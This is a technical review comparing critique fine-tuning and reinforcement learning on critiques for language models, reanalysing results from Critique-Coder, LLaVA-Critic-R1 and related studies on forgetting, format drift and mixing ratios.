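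Training settings matter too. Raising the learning rate (the size of each update) fivefold lowered the matched CFT model's average on six mathematics and science benchmarks from 39.3 to 30.1, but lowered CGD's only from 44.8 to 42.2. The CGD paper takes this as a sign that critique generation is an unstable objective. It is also a reason to doubt that any single setting shows what the objective does. Wang, Yue and Chen had used the higher rate successfully, but with batches of 512 examples instead of 64, so their model received about 100 updates from 50,000 examples, compared with about 1,560 from 100,000 in the CGD experiment.

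In the original CFT experiments, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's strict IFEval score rose from 26.6% to 33.5% after CFT, slightly more than after any form of solution imitation. The base model had never had instruction training, so it had little instruction-following ability to lose and may have gained from almost any set of questions and replies. The result is compatible with the fall in Llama, but it rules out the claim that predicting critiques always harms instruction following.

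Imitation can cause this kind of damage even without critiques. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 questions with short factual answers. In one case, SmolLM3-3B's IFEval score fell from 71% to 9% after it learned facts from recent biomedical articles. Across all their experiments, the typical reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of replies from which a script could extract no answer rose from 6% to 45%. Yet scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed when the researchers read the models' choices from the probabilities of the options instead of from written replies. The models had apparently kept most of their knowledge, but they had learned to reply in the style of their training data.

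The explanation that best fits all of this is that the model is imitating texts that look very different from its usual replies, such as critiques with a fixed ending or one-sentence factual answers. This could be tested directly by training one instruction-tuned model on the same critiques at several learning rates, with and without the fixed ending, and measuring its IFEval score after each run.

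### Supervised critics for images

Supervised critique training did much less damage in a second test, on a model that handles both images and text. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to imitate GPT-written judgments of answers to questions about images. Three runs used 113,000 judgments and updated different parts of the model. A fourth used only the 40,000 judgments that compare two answers.

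The researchers conclude that this training made the model substantially worse at producing its own answers. They mainly compare it with an untrained model that answered directly, although their standard evaluation prompt includes an instruction to think before answering. The untrained model's scores with that prompt, which they also report, are the fairer baseline.

| Model | General visual questions | Image reasoning | Judging |
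|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 58.6 | 42.1 | 61.3 |
| Untrained, thinking first | 57.4 | 43.2 | 62.0 |
| Four supervised runs | 56.0 to 57.1 | 42.9 to 44.1 | 61.9 to 62.5 |

Compared with the direct-answer baseline, general question answering fell by 1.5 to 2.6 points and image reasoning rose by 0.8 to 2.0. Compared with the thinking baseline, question answering fell by only 0.3 to 1.4 points, and image reasoning changed by −0.3 to +0.9. Part of the apparent effect of training therefore comes from the prompt. More surprisingly, imitating tens of thousands of judgments barely improved judging (last column). Reinforcement learning on 40,000 comparisons, without the written explanations, improved both judging and answering.

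### Why reinforcement learning may drift less

Imitation and reinforcement learning differ in which outputs they can make more likely. If $q(y)$ is the probability that a teacher writes output $y$, the average update is a sum over outputs, with these terms:

$$\text{imitation: } q(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) \qquad\quad \text{RL: } \pi_\theta(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

Reinforcement learning weights each output's contribution to the expected update by the policy's probability of writing it, $\pi_\theta(y)$, so an output that the policy almost never writes has almost no influence. Suppose the policy, when asked for a function, adds a verdict to one reply in 10,000. With eight samples per prompt, such a reply appears in about one group in 1,250, and training reinforces it only if it scores above the group's average. When the model imitates a teacher's critiques, by contrast, every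 critique contains a verdict.

Reinforcement learning on critique prompts rewards the verdict format, but those prompts specify the format, and a policy that already follows such instructions needs little change to comply. Base models often need a supervised stage first, which reintroduces imitation.

Measurements on other kinds of data are consistent with this reasoning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one target task at a time, which was IFEval, MMLU, or the number puzzle Countdown. They then tested the models on the other two tasks, as well as on MATH and two safety benchmarks. In the supervised runs, the models learned to imitate correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The RL runs used GRPO. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average loss on the other benchmarks in percentage points, where a negative loss is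 an improvement.

| Model and target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
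| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training hurt performance on other tasks more than GRPO did in every comparison, even though all its examples were correct. To find out why, the researchers removed parts of GRPO one at a time. Dropping the penalty for distance from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not use advantages, learned less but forgot about as little in most cases. That leaves the source of the training outputs as the main explanation. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

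Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a more general rule in *RL's Razor*. Forgetting depends on how far a model's outputs on the new task have moved from those of the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% with language models. Many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Imitation moves the model towards the teacher's outputs, however far away they are.

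If this rule is right, supervised training on suitable targets should also cause little forgetting. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model's own behaviour, and training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. However, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a mechanism closer to format drift. It proves, in a simple mathematical model of classification, that imitating correct examples can disrupt earlier predictions when training also fits the examples' style.

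The advantage of reinforcement learning may be smaller than these comparisons suggest. Chen, Razin and colleagues themselves found that a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting in supervised training, although the model then never reached the same target performance. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that many comparisons choose settings only for performance on the new task. When settings were also chosen for retention, supervised fine-tuning was highly competitive with self-distillation, a method that trains on the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual test problems in mathematics and programming and found that models trained with GRPO got worse at some of them. Replay, which brings earlier material back into training, reduced the lasting losses.

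Replay also works for imitation. Before fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues had each model answer 9,600 general instructions. They then mixed equal numbers of these answers and factual examples, and trained the model to keep its original token probabilities on the answers. The average decline on five general benchmarks shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned about as many new facts as without replay. In a simpler version that imitated the saved text, the decline was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the dataset's answers to the same instructions. The AceMath solutions that lowered CFT's mathematics scores were also not written by the model being trained, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy writes its own solutions to the task data.

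## Replacing a fifth of the task data with critiques

Critique-Coder, released in September 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, applies the idea behind Critique Fine-Tuning to reinforcement learning. Yubo Wang and Wenhu Chen worked on both papers. Ruan and colleagues turned a random fifth of a set of programming problems into critique prompts and trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the mix. These models scored higher on programming benchmarks than models trained on the same problems as tasks only. The team also tried larger shares of critiques with the 4B model, and the benefit disappeared when critiques replaced all the tasks. They attribute this to a bias toward judging, which they did not measure.

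### Building the hybrid dataset

The problems come from the seed set of rStar-Coder, a competitive programming dataset. The seed set had 29,365 problems, with an average of 87 tests each and an average test input of about 96,000 characters. Running all the tests on every program the policy writes would take too long, so the researchers dropped tests longer than 200 tokens and sampled up to 30 of the remaining tests for each problem. This left 23,069 problems, with an average of 24 tests each and an average input of 40 characters.

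Tests with shorter inputs make training faster, but they are probably also more lenient. A program that compares every pair of numbers in a list gives the right answer for ten numbers but may run out of time on 100,000. With only short inputs left, few tests can catch such a program.

The problems are moderately hard for Qwen3-4B, the smaller model. Before training, it solved 43.7% of them on the first attempt and 53.0% at least once in four attempts. Its answers averaged 13,732 tokens because the researchers ran it in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before replying.

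They then randomly converted 20% of the data, about 4,600 problems, into critique data and left about 18,450 as tasks. Because a converted problem no longer appears as a task, the hybrid dataset is the same size as the task-only dataset, and a policy trained on it gets a fifth less practice at solving problems. The critique data must make up for that loss before it can produce any overall improvement.

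Each critique prompt needs a candidate program, so the researchers had Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a larger coding model from the same family, attempt the problems. They extracted its code, discarded empty code blocks, and ran the remaining programs on the filtered tests. Because these programs are fixed, the policy cannot make judging easier by writing bad ones. They don't describe any step to balance correct and incorrect programs.

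A candidate gets the label T if it passes more than 80% of its tests, and F otherwise. The researchers chose this lenient rule because some tests run for so long that a correct program can time out and look wrong. However, faulty programs can also get the label T. For example, another attempt at the second-largest problem has the single line `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, which handles duplicates correctly but crashes on any list with fewer than two distinct values. If 3 of 30 tests contain such a list, the program passes 27 tests, or 90%, and gets the label T. A critique that points out the crash and concludes with F then earns no reward, while one that overlooks the crash and concludes with T earns full reward. The researchers do not report how many candidates passed between 80% and 100% of their tests, so it is unclear how often this happened.

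### The training loop

Each training step has five parts.

1. The program draws a batch of 128 prompts from the hybrid dataset. On average, about 26 of them are critique prompts and 102 are tasks.
2. The policy writes eight outputs for each prompt, or 1,024 in all.
3. A script scores the outputs. On a critique prompt, it looks for the verdict inside the conclusion marker and gives 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 if it does not match or is missing. On a task, it extracts the code block, runs the program and gives the fraction of tests passed.
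4. GRPO computes each output's advantage within its group of eight.
5. A single update changes the policy's parameters using the advantages from the whole batch.

In the algorithm Ruan and colleagues give, all eight outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so GRPO never compares a critique with a program. The two kinds of data affect each other only through the shared model parameters, although the paper says that task outcomes and critique guidance jointly shape the advantage.

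Programs can earn partial credit, unlike verdicts, and this matters with problems this hard. Suppose one of eight programs passes 40% of the tests, two pass 20% and five pass none. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the best program gets an advantage of about +2.1, the next two get about +0.7, and the other five about −0.7. With all-or-nothing scoring, all eight would get zero reward and the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

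In the first phase of training, the researchers capped outputs at 16,000 tokens and multiplied the critique reward by 0.8 to keep it from dominating. Once rewards had levelled off, they began a second phase with a limit of 32,000 tokens. They set the clipping limits unevenly, at 0.2 below and 0.3 above. If a token in a successful output has probability 0.40, training can therefore reward increases up to 0.52, instead of 0.48 with an even limit of 0.2, which leaves more room for unusual choices to become more likely. The run made one pass through the data, or about 180 batches. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

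### Results against task-only RL

The comparison models received the same training on the same problems, but every problem was presented as a task. The researchers tested all the models on LiveCodeBench, EvalPlus, BigCodeBench, and Aider-Polyglot. The EvalPlus score is an average over two sets of short Python exercises and a stricter version of each. BigCodeBench problems require programs that combine several software libraries, and the researchers also report scores on its hard subset. Aider-Polyglot covers several programming languages. All scores are percentages.

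| Benchmark | 4B: before RL | 4B: task-only | 4B: 20% critiques | 8B: before RL | 8B: task-only | 8B: 20% critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 85.2 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 42.0 | 40.6 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 20.9 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 21.8 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 34.5 | 35.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.2 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
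| Average | 44.8 | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |

The mixture beat task-only RL by an average of 1.5 points with the 4B model and 1.7 with the 8B model. It won nine of the ten comparisons and tied the other, on BigCodeBench-Hard with the 4B model. Ruan and colleagues therefore very slightly overstate the result when they write in their ICLR abstract that their model outperforms the baselines on all benchmarks.

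Part of the mixture's lead comes from a weak baseline, since task-only RL raised the 4B model's average by only 0.9 points and lowered its scores on EvalPlus and BigCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, the mixture leads by 2.5 points because it gained 1.1 over the starting model while the task-only model lost 1.4. The training problems come from competitive programming, so training on tasks alone may have specialised the policy in that style and made it worse at using library calls. The critique prompts may have helped by making the training data more varied, regardless of what the policy learned about judging.

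The nine wins out of ten come from only two pairs of training runs, and a run that happens to go well can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. They are therefore weaker evidence against chance than nine wins in ten independent comparisons would be. The researchers report no repeat runs, so the size of this effect has to be estimated from other work. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for programming, repeated its runs with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. LiveCodeBench scores had a standard deviation across seeds of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points for its 7B models and about half a point or less for its 32B models. In supervised fine-tuning, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the seed moved scores about twice as much as the usual error bar implies, because it leaves out differences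 between training runs.

If the averages in the table vary as much as those 7B scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points. A lead of 1.5 or 1.7 in one pair of runs could then easily be luck. The two pairs together are more convincing, because their mean lead of 1.6 is between 1.6 and 2.3 standard deviations from zero. The average over five benchmarks may also vary less than a single benchmark does, which would strengthen the evidence. The benefit is probably real, though a few more seeds could still overturn that conclusion.

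A smaller problem is that the researchers picked each model's best checkpoint on LiveCodeBench and then reported the LiveCodeBench score, so that score is probably somewhat too high for every trained model. The main result does not depend on LiveCodeBench, since leaving it out reduces the 4B model's lead over task-only RL from 1.5 points to 1.2 and raises the 8B model's from 1.7 to about 1.85.

The critiques' contribution is less clear. The researchers compared outputs on LiveCodeBench and found that the mixed model reasoned longer before answering and put more explanatory comments in its code. They take this as evidence of better reasoning and critique, but longer reasoning can raise scores by itself. When they made the mixed 4B model reason longer at test time, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 59.0 to 62.0 after four rounds of extension. A fair test of what the critiques add would give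 the task-only model the same amount of reasoning.

The mixed run's prompts also included about 4,600 candidate programs written by a larger model, many of them presumably correct, while the task-only run's prompts included none. Because these programs were only part of the prompt, the policy did not learn to imitate them directly. But by explaining why a good program works, a policy might pick up a technique it would not have found alone. One could check this by showing the same programs to a policy and rewarding it for writing a solution instead of a verdict.

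Comparisons with other companies' models are weak evidence about the effect of mixing. The 8B model scored 60.8 on LiveCodeBench, above the 59.5 that the researchers list for OpenAI's o1, but it had already scored 57.5 before any of this training.

### Four mixing ratios

To find out how much critique data to use, Ruan and colleagues trained the 4B model with critiques making up 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the examples. They kept the total number of examples and the training settings fixed. The last column of the table averages the scores on the four benchmarks other than BigCodeBench-Hard.

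| Share of critiques | EvalPlus | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | Aider-Polyglot | LiveCodeBench | Average | Average without Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.2 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 50.8 |
| 0% | 84.9 | 40.6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 45.7 | 51.4 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 59.0 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| 50% | 86.5 | 42.4 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 52.2 |
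| 100% | 85.2 | 41.6 | 17.6 | 21.3 | 56.6 | 44.5 | 51.2 |

The 50% run averages 0.5 points above task-only RL and 1.0 below the 20% run. Neither difference is reliable given the noise estimated above, although a rise followed by a fall is what one would expect if some critique data helps and too much hurts. Most of the gap between the 20% and 50% runs also comes from LiveCodeBench, the benchmark used to choose the checkpoints. Without it, their averages are about 44.3 and 43.8.

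In the 50% run, the policy had only half as many problems to solve in training as the task-only policy, and it did at least as well on average. Either critiques are a reasonable substitute for some of the solving practice, or the second half of that practice added little on this dataset. The second explanation is plausible because task-only RL gained just 0.9 points from all 23,069 problems.

The researchers report that when all the training data is critiques, performance "drops significantly across multiple benchmarks". Compared with task-only RL, it fell on two of the five benchmarks, by 5.4 points on BigCodeBench-Hard and 2.3 on Aider-Polyglot. It was the same on LiveCodeBench, 0.3 points higher on EvalPlus and 1.0 higher on BigCodeBench. Without BigCodeBench-Hard, the critique-only model averages 51.2 and the task-only model 51.4, both above the untrained model. The evidence that critique-only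 training damaged this model therefore comes almost entirely from BigCodeBench-Hard.

The LiveCodeBench score is the most surprising number in the row. The critique-only policy was never rewarded for writing a program, yet it improved on contest problems by 2.4 points, exactly as much as the task-only policy, which was rewarded for nothing else. Checkpoint selection may have inflated this score, but the task-only checkpoint was selected the same way.

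### What happened on BigCodeBench-Hard

BigCodeBench-Hard has only 148 tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024), so a score of 23.0% means 34 solved tasks and 17.6% means 26. The 5.4-point fall that dominates the 100% row is a difference of eight tasks. The untrained model solved 31 tasks and the 50% model solved 33. Ruan and colleagues' claim that the 50% mixture degrades on harder subsets such as this one therefore rests, for BigCodeBench-Hard, on a difference of one task, 33 against 34.

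All the reported scores on this benchmark correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each model had one attempt per task. The researchers sampled answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6), so the same model could get a different score on a second attempt. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repetitions. The largest deviations came from tests even smaller than BigCodeBench-Hard, such as one with 30 problems, so the noise here should be lower, but a difference of eight tasks could still be due to chance. Small tests can also rank models differently from larger ones. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, Verma (2026) describes a ranking from 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

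The probability of a gap of eight arising by chance depends on how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on 20 tasks, the task-only model solved 14 of them and the critique-only model solved the other 6. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. With only 12 disagreements, the split would be 10 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The researchers do not publish the number of disagreements. Both percentages understate the role of chance because they ignore differences between training runs and the fact that this column stands out for having the largest change of the five.

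These tasks may still expose a weakness. According to Hugging Face, a task is in the hard subset if it needs more than two libraries, its reference solution is longer than the benchmark's average of 426 tokens, and fewer than half of the models on the leaderboard solved it. The hard tasks are part of the full benchmark, on which the critique-only model did better than the task-only model. If both scores come from the same answers, the critique-only model must have led by more than eight tasks on the rest of the benchmark to make up for its eight-task deficit on the hard subset. Training only on critiques may have helped with the easier library tasks and hurt on the harder ones. That pattern fits a specific problem with long or complicated programs better than a general loss of programming ability.

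### Format shift and rival explanations

Ruan and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between training and use. They argue that a policy that has only practised judging becomes biased toward judging, while benchmarks require it to produce long solutions, especially on harder problems. They state this bias as a fact, alongside the risk of format shift, when describing the dataset, but call the same explanation a hypothesis when discussing the ratio experiment, which is the accurate description.

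The ICLR version of the paper gives no counts that could confirm this, such as how many replies contained no program, ended in a verdict, or reached the length limit unfinished. Its analysis of reasoning length and code comments compares the mixed model with the task-only model, so it does not address critique-only training. Other researchers cannot easily get these counts from the model itself, because the collection that Ruan and colleagues published on Hugging Face includes the 4B and 8B Critique-Coder models and the critique data, but no critique-only model.

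The scores make a general format shift unlikely. Suppose the critique-only policy left out the program in the same share of its replies on every benchmark. That share would have to be about 24% to lower the number of solved hard tasks from 34 to 26. It would also lower EvalPlus from 84.9 to about 65, BigCodeBench from 40.6 to about 31 and LiveCodeBench from 56.6 to about 43. The actual scores were 85.2, 41.6 and 56.6. At most 14.8% of the EvalPlus answers can have lacked a working program for any reason, and the untrained model failed just as often.

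This fits the earlier argument that reinforcement learning changes formats less than imitation does. In thinking mode, the policy's outputs for both kinds of prompt begin with long reasoning and differ only at the end.

Overfocus on judging is harder to rule out, because the model could still write long programs but write them worse. This would hurt hard tasks more than easy ones, as observed. But it should also hurt results on LiveCodeBench, where the mixed 4B model used about 13,000 tokens per question, and the critique-only policy did as well there as the task-only policy. Overfocus can explain the results only if it harms performance on tasks that use many libraries but not on contest problems, which resemble the training data.

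A simpler explanation is lack of practice. The task-only policy earned rewards for complete programs and the critique-only policy for single letters at the end of its reasoning, so only the task-only policy practised turning a plan into a long program that runs. If so, training on critiques did no harm but was less useful than training on tasks. The critique-only model should then perform about as well as the untrained one, and the averages of 44.5 and 44.8 fit that prediction well. Lack of practice explains only part of the result on BigCodeBench-Hard, where the critique-only model solved five fewer tasks than the untrained model, because it can explain a failure to improve but not a decline.

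The lenient labels are another possible explanation. If training rewards a policy for approving programs that fail up to a fifth of their tests, the policy may learn to ignore rare inputs, both in its critiques and in its own programs. The 80% threshold would then be at fault, not critique data in general. However, this effect should also lower the score on EvalPlus, which includes stricter versions of its exercises, and that score did not fall.

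Chance is the simplest explanation for the row. The critique-only average is 1.3 points below task-only RL, which is about one standard deviation for a difference between two runs by the estimate above. Most of that gap comes from eight tasks. The proposed bias toward judging may still exist, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer that explanation. A better test would be to train the critique-only model with several seeds on the released data, count missing programs and unfinished answers on each benchmark, and read the failures on BigCodeBench-Hard. If those failures are complete programs that misuse a library, format shift is the wrong explanation.

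### Twenty percent as a default

The ratio experiment supports 20% as a reasonable starting point for projects with a similar setup: a small Qwen3 reasoning model, contest problems with tests, and candidate programs from a stronger model. Ruan and colleagues compared ratios only on the 4B model. A 20% mixture also beat task-only RL on the 8B model, which strengthens the case for 20% over no critiques, but they tried no other mixtures at that size, so the result doesn't show whether 20% is better than other shares.

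The experiment also doesn't show which ratio is best. It tested critique shares of only 0%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with one run at each. The best share could be 10% or 40%, and even 50% could match 20% in a repeat. The researchers call 20% a "best practice", but four single runs can't establish that. The results do suggest that the share doesn't have to be exact, since neither mixture scored below task-only RL on average, even with half the tasks replaced.

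The result also applies only to replacing tasks with critiques. A developer who keeps all the tasks and adds critique prompts loses no solving practice but uses more computation, so the proper baseline would be a task-only run with the same extra computation. The best share of critiques probably also depends on how much the replaced tasks would have helped. The last few thousand tasks in this dataset seem to have contributed little. Each replaced task could reduce performance more where task-only RL brings large gains, as in the mathematics experiments of Yang and colleagues.

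The researchers chose the ratio for its effect on solving. They report no judging accuracy for any of the four runs, so the experiment cannot show whether 4,600 critique prompts are enough to train a good judge, or how much better a judge the 50% mixture would have produced. For a developer who wants both skills, better judging might be worth losing a point of solving accuracy.

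## Reinforcement learning on critiques alone

When Ruan and colleagues trained a programming model on critiques alone, its benchmark average ended slightly below both its starting score and the score from task-only RL, by margins that could be due to chance. In three other studies that made the same comparison, two on mathematics and one on questions about images, models trained only on critiques seem to have become better at solving problems. The critique-only models ended anywhere from 19 points behind task-only RL to slightly ahead of it.

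### Judging prepared solutions

Yang and colleagues used about 16,000 problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a public set of mathematics problems. For critique-only RL, they sampled ten solutions to each problem in advance and built a fixed set with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Task-only RL used the same problems. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The last column is the critique-only gain divided by the task-only gain.

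| Starting model | Before RL | Critique-only RL | Task-only RL | Share of task-only gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 33% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 20.1 | 37.9 | 25% |

Critique-only RL raised every model's score on every benchmark. Task-only RL raised scores more in all 25 comparisons, with average gaps of 8 to 19 points, so the difference between the two methods is very unlikely to be due to chance.

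The "before RL" scores were measured after the short supervised stage on GPT-5 critiques. That stage might have damaged the models, in which case RL only repaired them. *MGE-PO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematics, reports scores for the original Qwen2.5-7B of 61.8 on MATH-500 and 20.0 on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Yang and colleagues' model scored 55.6 and 35.0 after the supervised stage, and their critique-only model reached 65.1 and 47.5, above both starting points. In *MGE-PO*, ordinary GRPO raised the original model's scores to 76.7 and 58.7, close to the 75.4 and 60.0 from Yang and colleagues' task-only run, so their baseline looks normal. The two papers sampled answers differently, so this is only a rough check.

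Some of the gain may be unrelated to judging. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 base models score much lower when the prompt uses the official chat template, the markup that separates a user's turn from the model's. RL may therefore improve such a model's scores partly by adapting it to the template. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, and they traced this to test problems in its pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the Llama 3.1 base model. Random rewards brought the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 little or no benefit.

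The last two rows of the table are therefore important. Llama and Mistral both gained more than five points from critiques, although they had already had instruction training and so had less to learn about templates. Llama also shows little sign of having memorised the test.

The models' skill at judging solutions is a poor predictor of how much their own solving improved. On tests where random guessing would score 50%, the critique-only Qwen models judged 73.8%, 63.4% and 57.0% of solutions correctly, from largest to smallest. The smallest model judged barely better than chance, yet its solving improved by 6.2 points, nearly as much as the largest model's. Redoing parts of a calculation to check it may be useful practice even for a model that never becomes a good judge.

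### Judging the policy's own solutions

Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) got much better results with the same problem set. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps each. The critique-only policy judged a filtered and balanced selection of its own latest solutions. The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, and average answer length in tokens.

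| Model | Accuracy: critique-only | Accuracy: task-only | Length: critique-only | Length: task-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 21.7 | 20.2 | 1,227 | 1,604 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29.5 | 28.5 | 1,936 | 3,273 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 | 38.9 | 1,152 | 4,458 |

The differences in average accuracy are no larger than one would expect between repeats of the same run, so the researchers' word "comparable" is fair. At 7B, the differences on individual benchmarks are larger. The critique-only model led by 3.8 points on MATH-500 and by 3.1 on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a hard 2024 competition. The task-only model led by 5.6 on AMC23 and by 6.4 on AIME25, which comes from the same competition a year later.

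Chen and colleagues don't report the models' average scores on these benchmarks before training. Those scores matter because matching task-only RL would mean little if task-only RL had not improved the models. Some of them are available from other sources.

| Model | Benchmarks | Untrained | Critique-only | Task-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva, AIME25 (majority vote) | 23.1 | 25.1 | 23.4 |
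| 3B | AMC23, AIME24, AIME25 | 14.8 | 20.7 | 22.4 |
| 7B | MATH-500, AIME24, AIME25 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 35.1 |

The first row comes from a test by Chen and colleagues in which each model answered each question 32 times and its most common answer was scored. The untrained 3B scores come from *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) and are probably too low, because that paper cut answers off at 2,048 tokens. The untrained 7B scores come from Wu and colleagues for MATH-500 and AIME24, and from *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) for AIME25. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences* also reports 9.4 on AIME24 instead of 12.9, and using that score would lower the untrained average to 30.3.

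By these figures, critique-only RL improved all three models, so its parity with task-only RL doesn't mean that both methods failed. The task-only baseline was weak in places, though. At 1.5B, a thousand steps of task-only RL added 0.3 points under majority voting. At 7B, it raised AIME25 from 7.7 to 18.1 but seems to have lowered MATH-500 from 73.7 to 70.9. In the two studies mentioned above, GRPO took the less capable base model to about 76 on MATH-500. The critique-only model scored 74.7 on that benchmark, only a point above the untrained model, so its lead over the task-only model is mostly due to the task-only model's decline.

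Memorised test problems further complicate the comparison. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 21% of MATH-500 and 34% of an AMC set, but for none of AIME25 and almost none of Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics problems. On Minerva, critique-only and task-only RL are within 0.1 points of each other at both 3B and 7B. On AIME25, task-only RL leads at both sizes, but its 7B lead is about two problems out of 30. The results on these two cleaner tests are also consistent with rough parity, and they don't support a claim that critiques are better.

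The most striking result is that the critique-only model gave shorter answers, using about a quarter of the tokens at 7B. Chen and colleagues propose that a model trained to judge its own work checks itself when something is wrong and skips the needless checks that fill other models' reasoning. To test this, they collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite it into unfinished solutions with mistakes inserted. Each model then continued these solutions, and the critique-only model reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained and task-only models did.

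That is good evidence of better error repair, but it doesn't show that error repair shortened the answers. Only the task-only run rewarded solutions, so only its reward could directly affect their length. The one-quarter difference in length could come from solutions growing longer under task-only RL as easily as from solutions shrinking under critique training. The untrained model's average length on the same benchmarks would help distinguish these explanations.

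### Judging answers about images

The third experiment is the LLaVA-Critic-R1 project, whose supervised runs barely improved judging. In its main run, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 40,000 preference judgments. Each prompt contained an image, a question and two answers by other models. The policy had to pick the better answer or declare a tie. It earned a reward of 0.9 for matching the human or GPT label and another 0.1 for putting its reasoning between thinking tags and its verdict in a box.

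The untrained model averaged 54.28 on 24 benchmarks when answering directly and 54.37 when prompted to think first. After training, the average was 57.38. Two of the benchmarks test judging ability. Without them, the average rose from 53.7 (thinking first) to 56.4, and scores improved on 21 of the remaining 22. Practice at judging therefore did help this model answer questions, although the 24-benchmark average somewhat overstates the effect.

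Wang and colleagues considered two explanations. Comparing answers forces the policy to look for details that don't match the image, which might sharpen its perception. The format reward might also teach it to reason before answering, which would help on almost any task. To isolate the second effect, they repeated the training on the same 40,000 prompts but rewarded only the format, not the verdict. For a task-only comparison, they used ThinkLite-VL-7B, which started from the same model and trained on 70,000 problems in mathematics, image understanding and charts.

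| Model (all prompted to think first) | General visual questions | Image reasoning | Charts | Video | Average without judging | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.4 | 43.2 | 72.9 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Format reward only | 57.4 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Critique-only RL | 60.7 | 45.8 | 74.5 | 53.2 | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Task-only RL | 60.2 | 46.9 | 75.2 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 57.2 |

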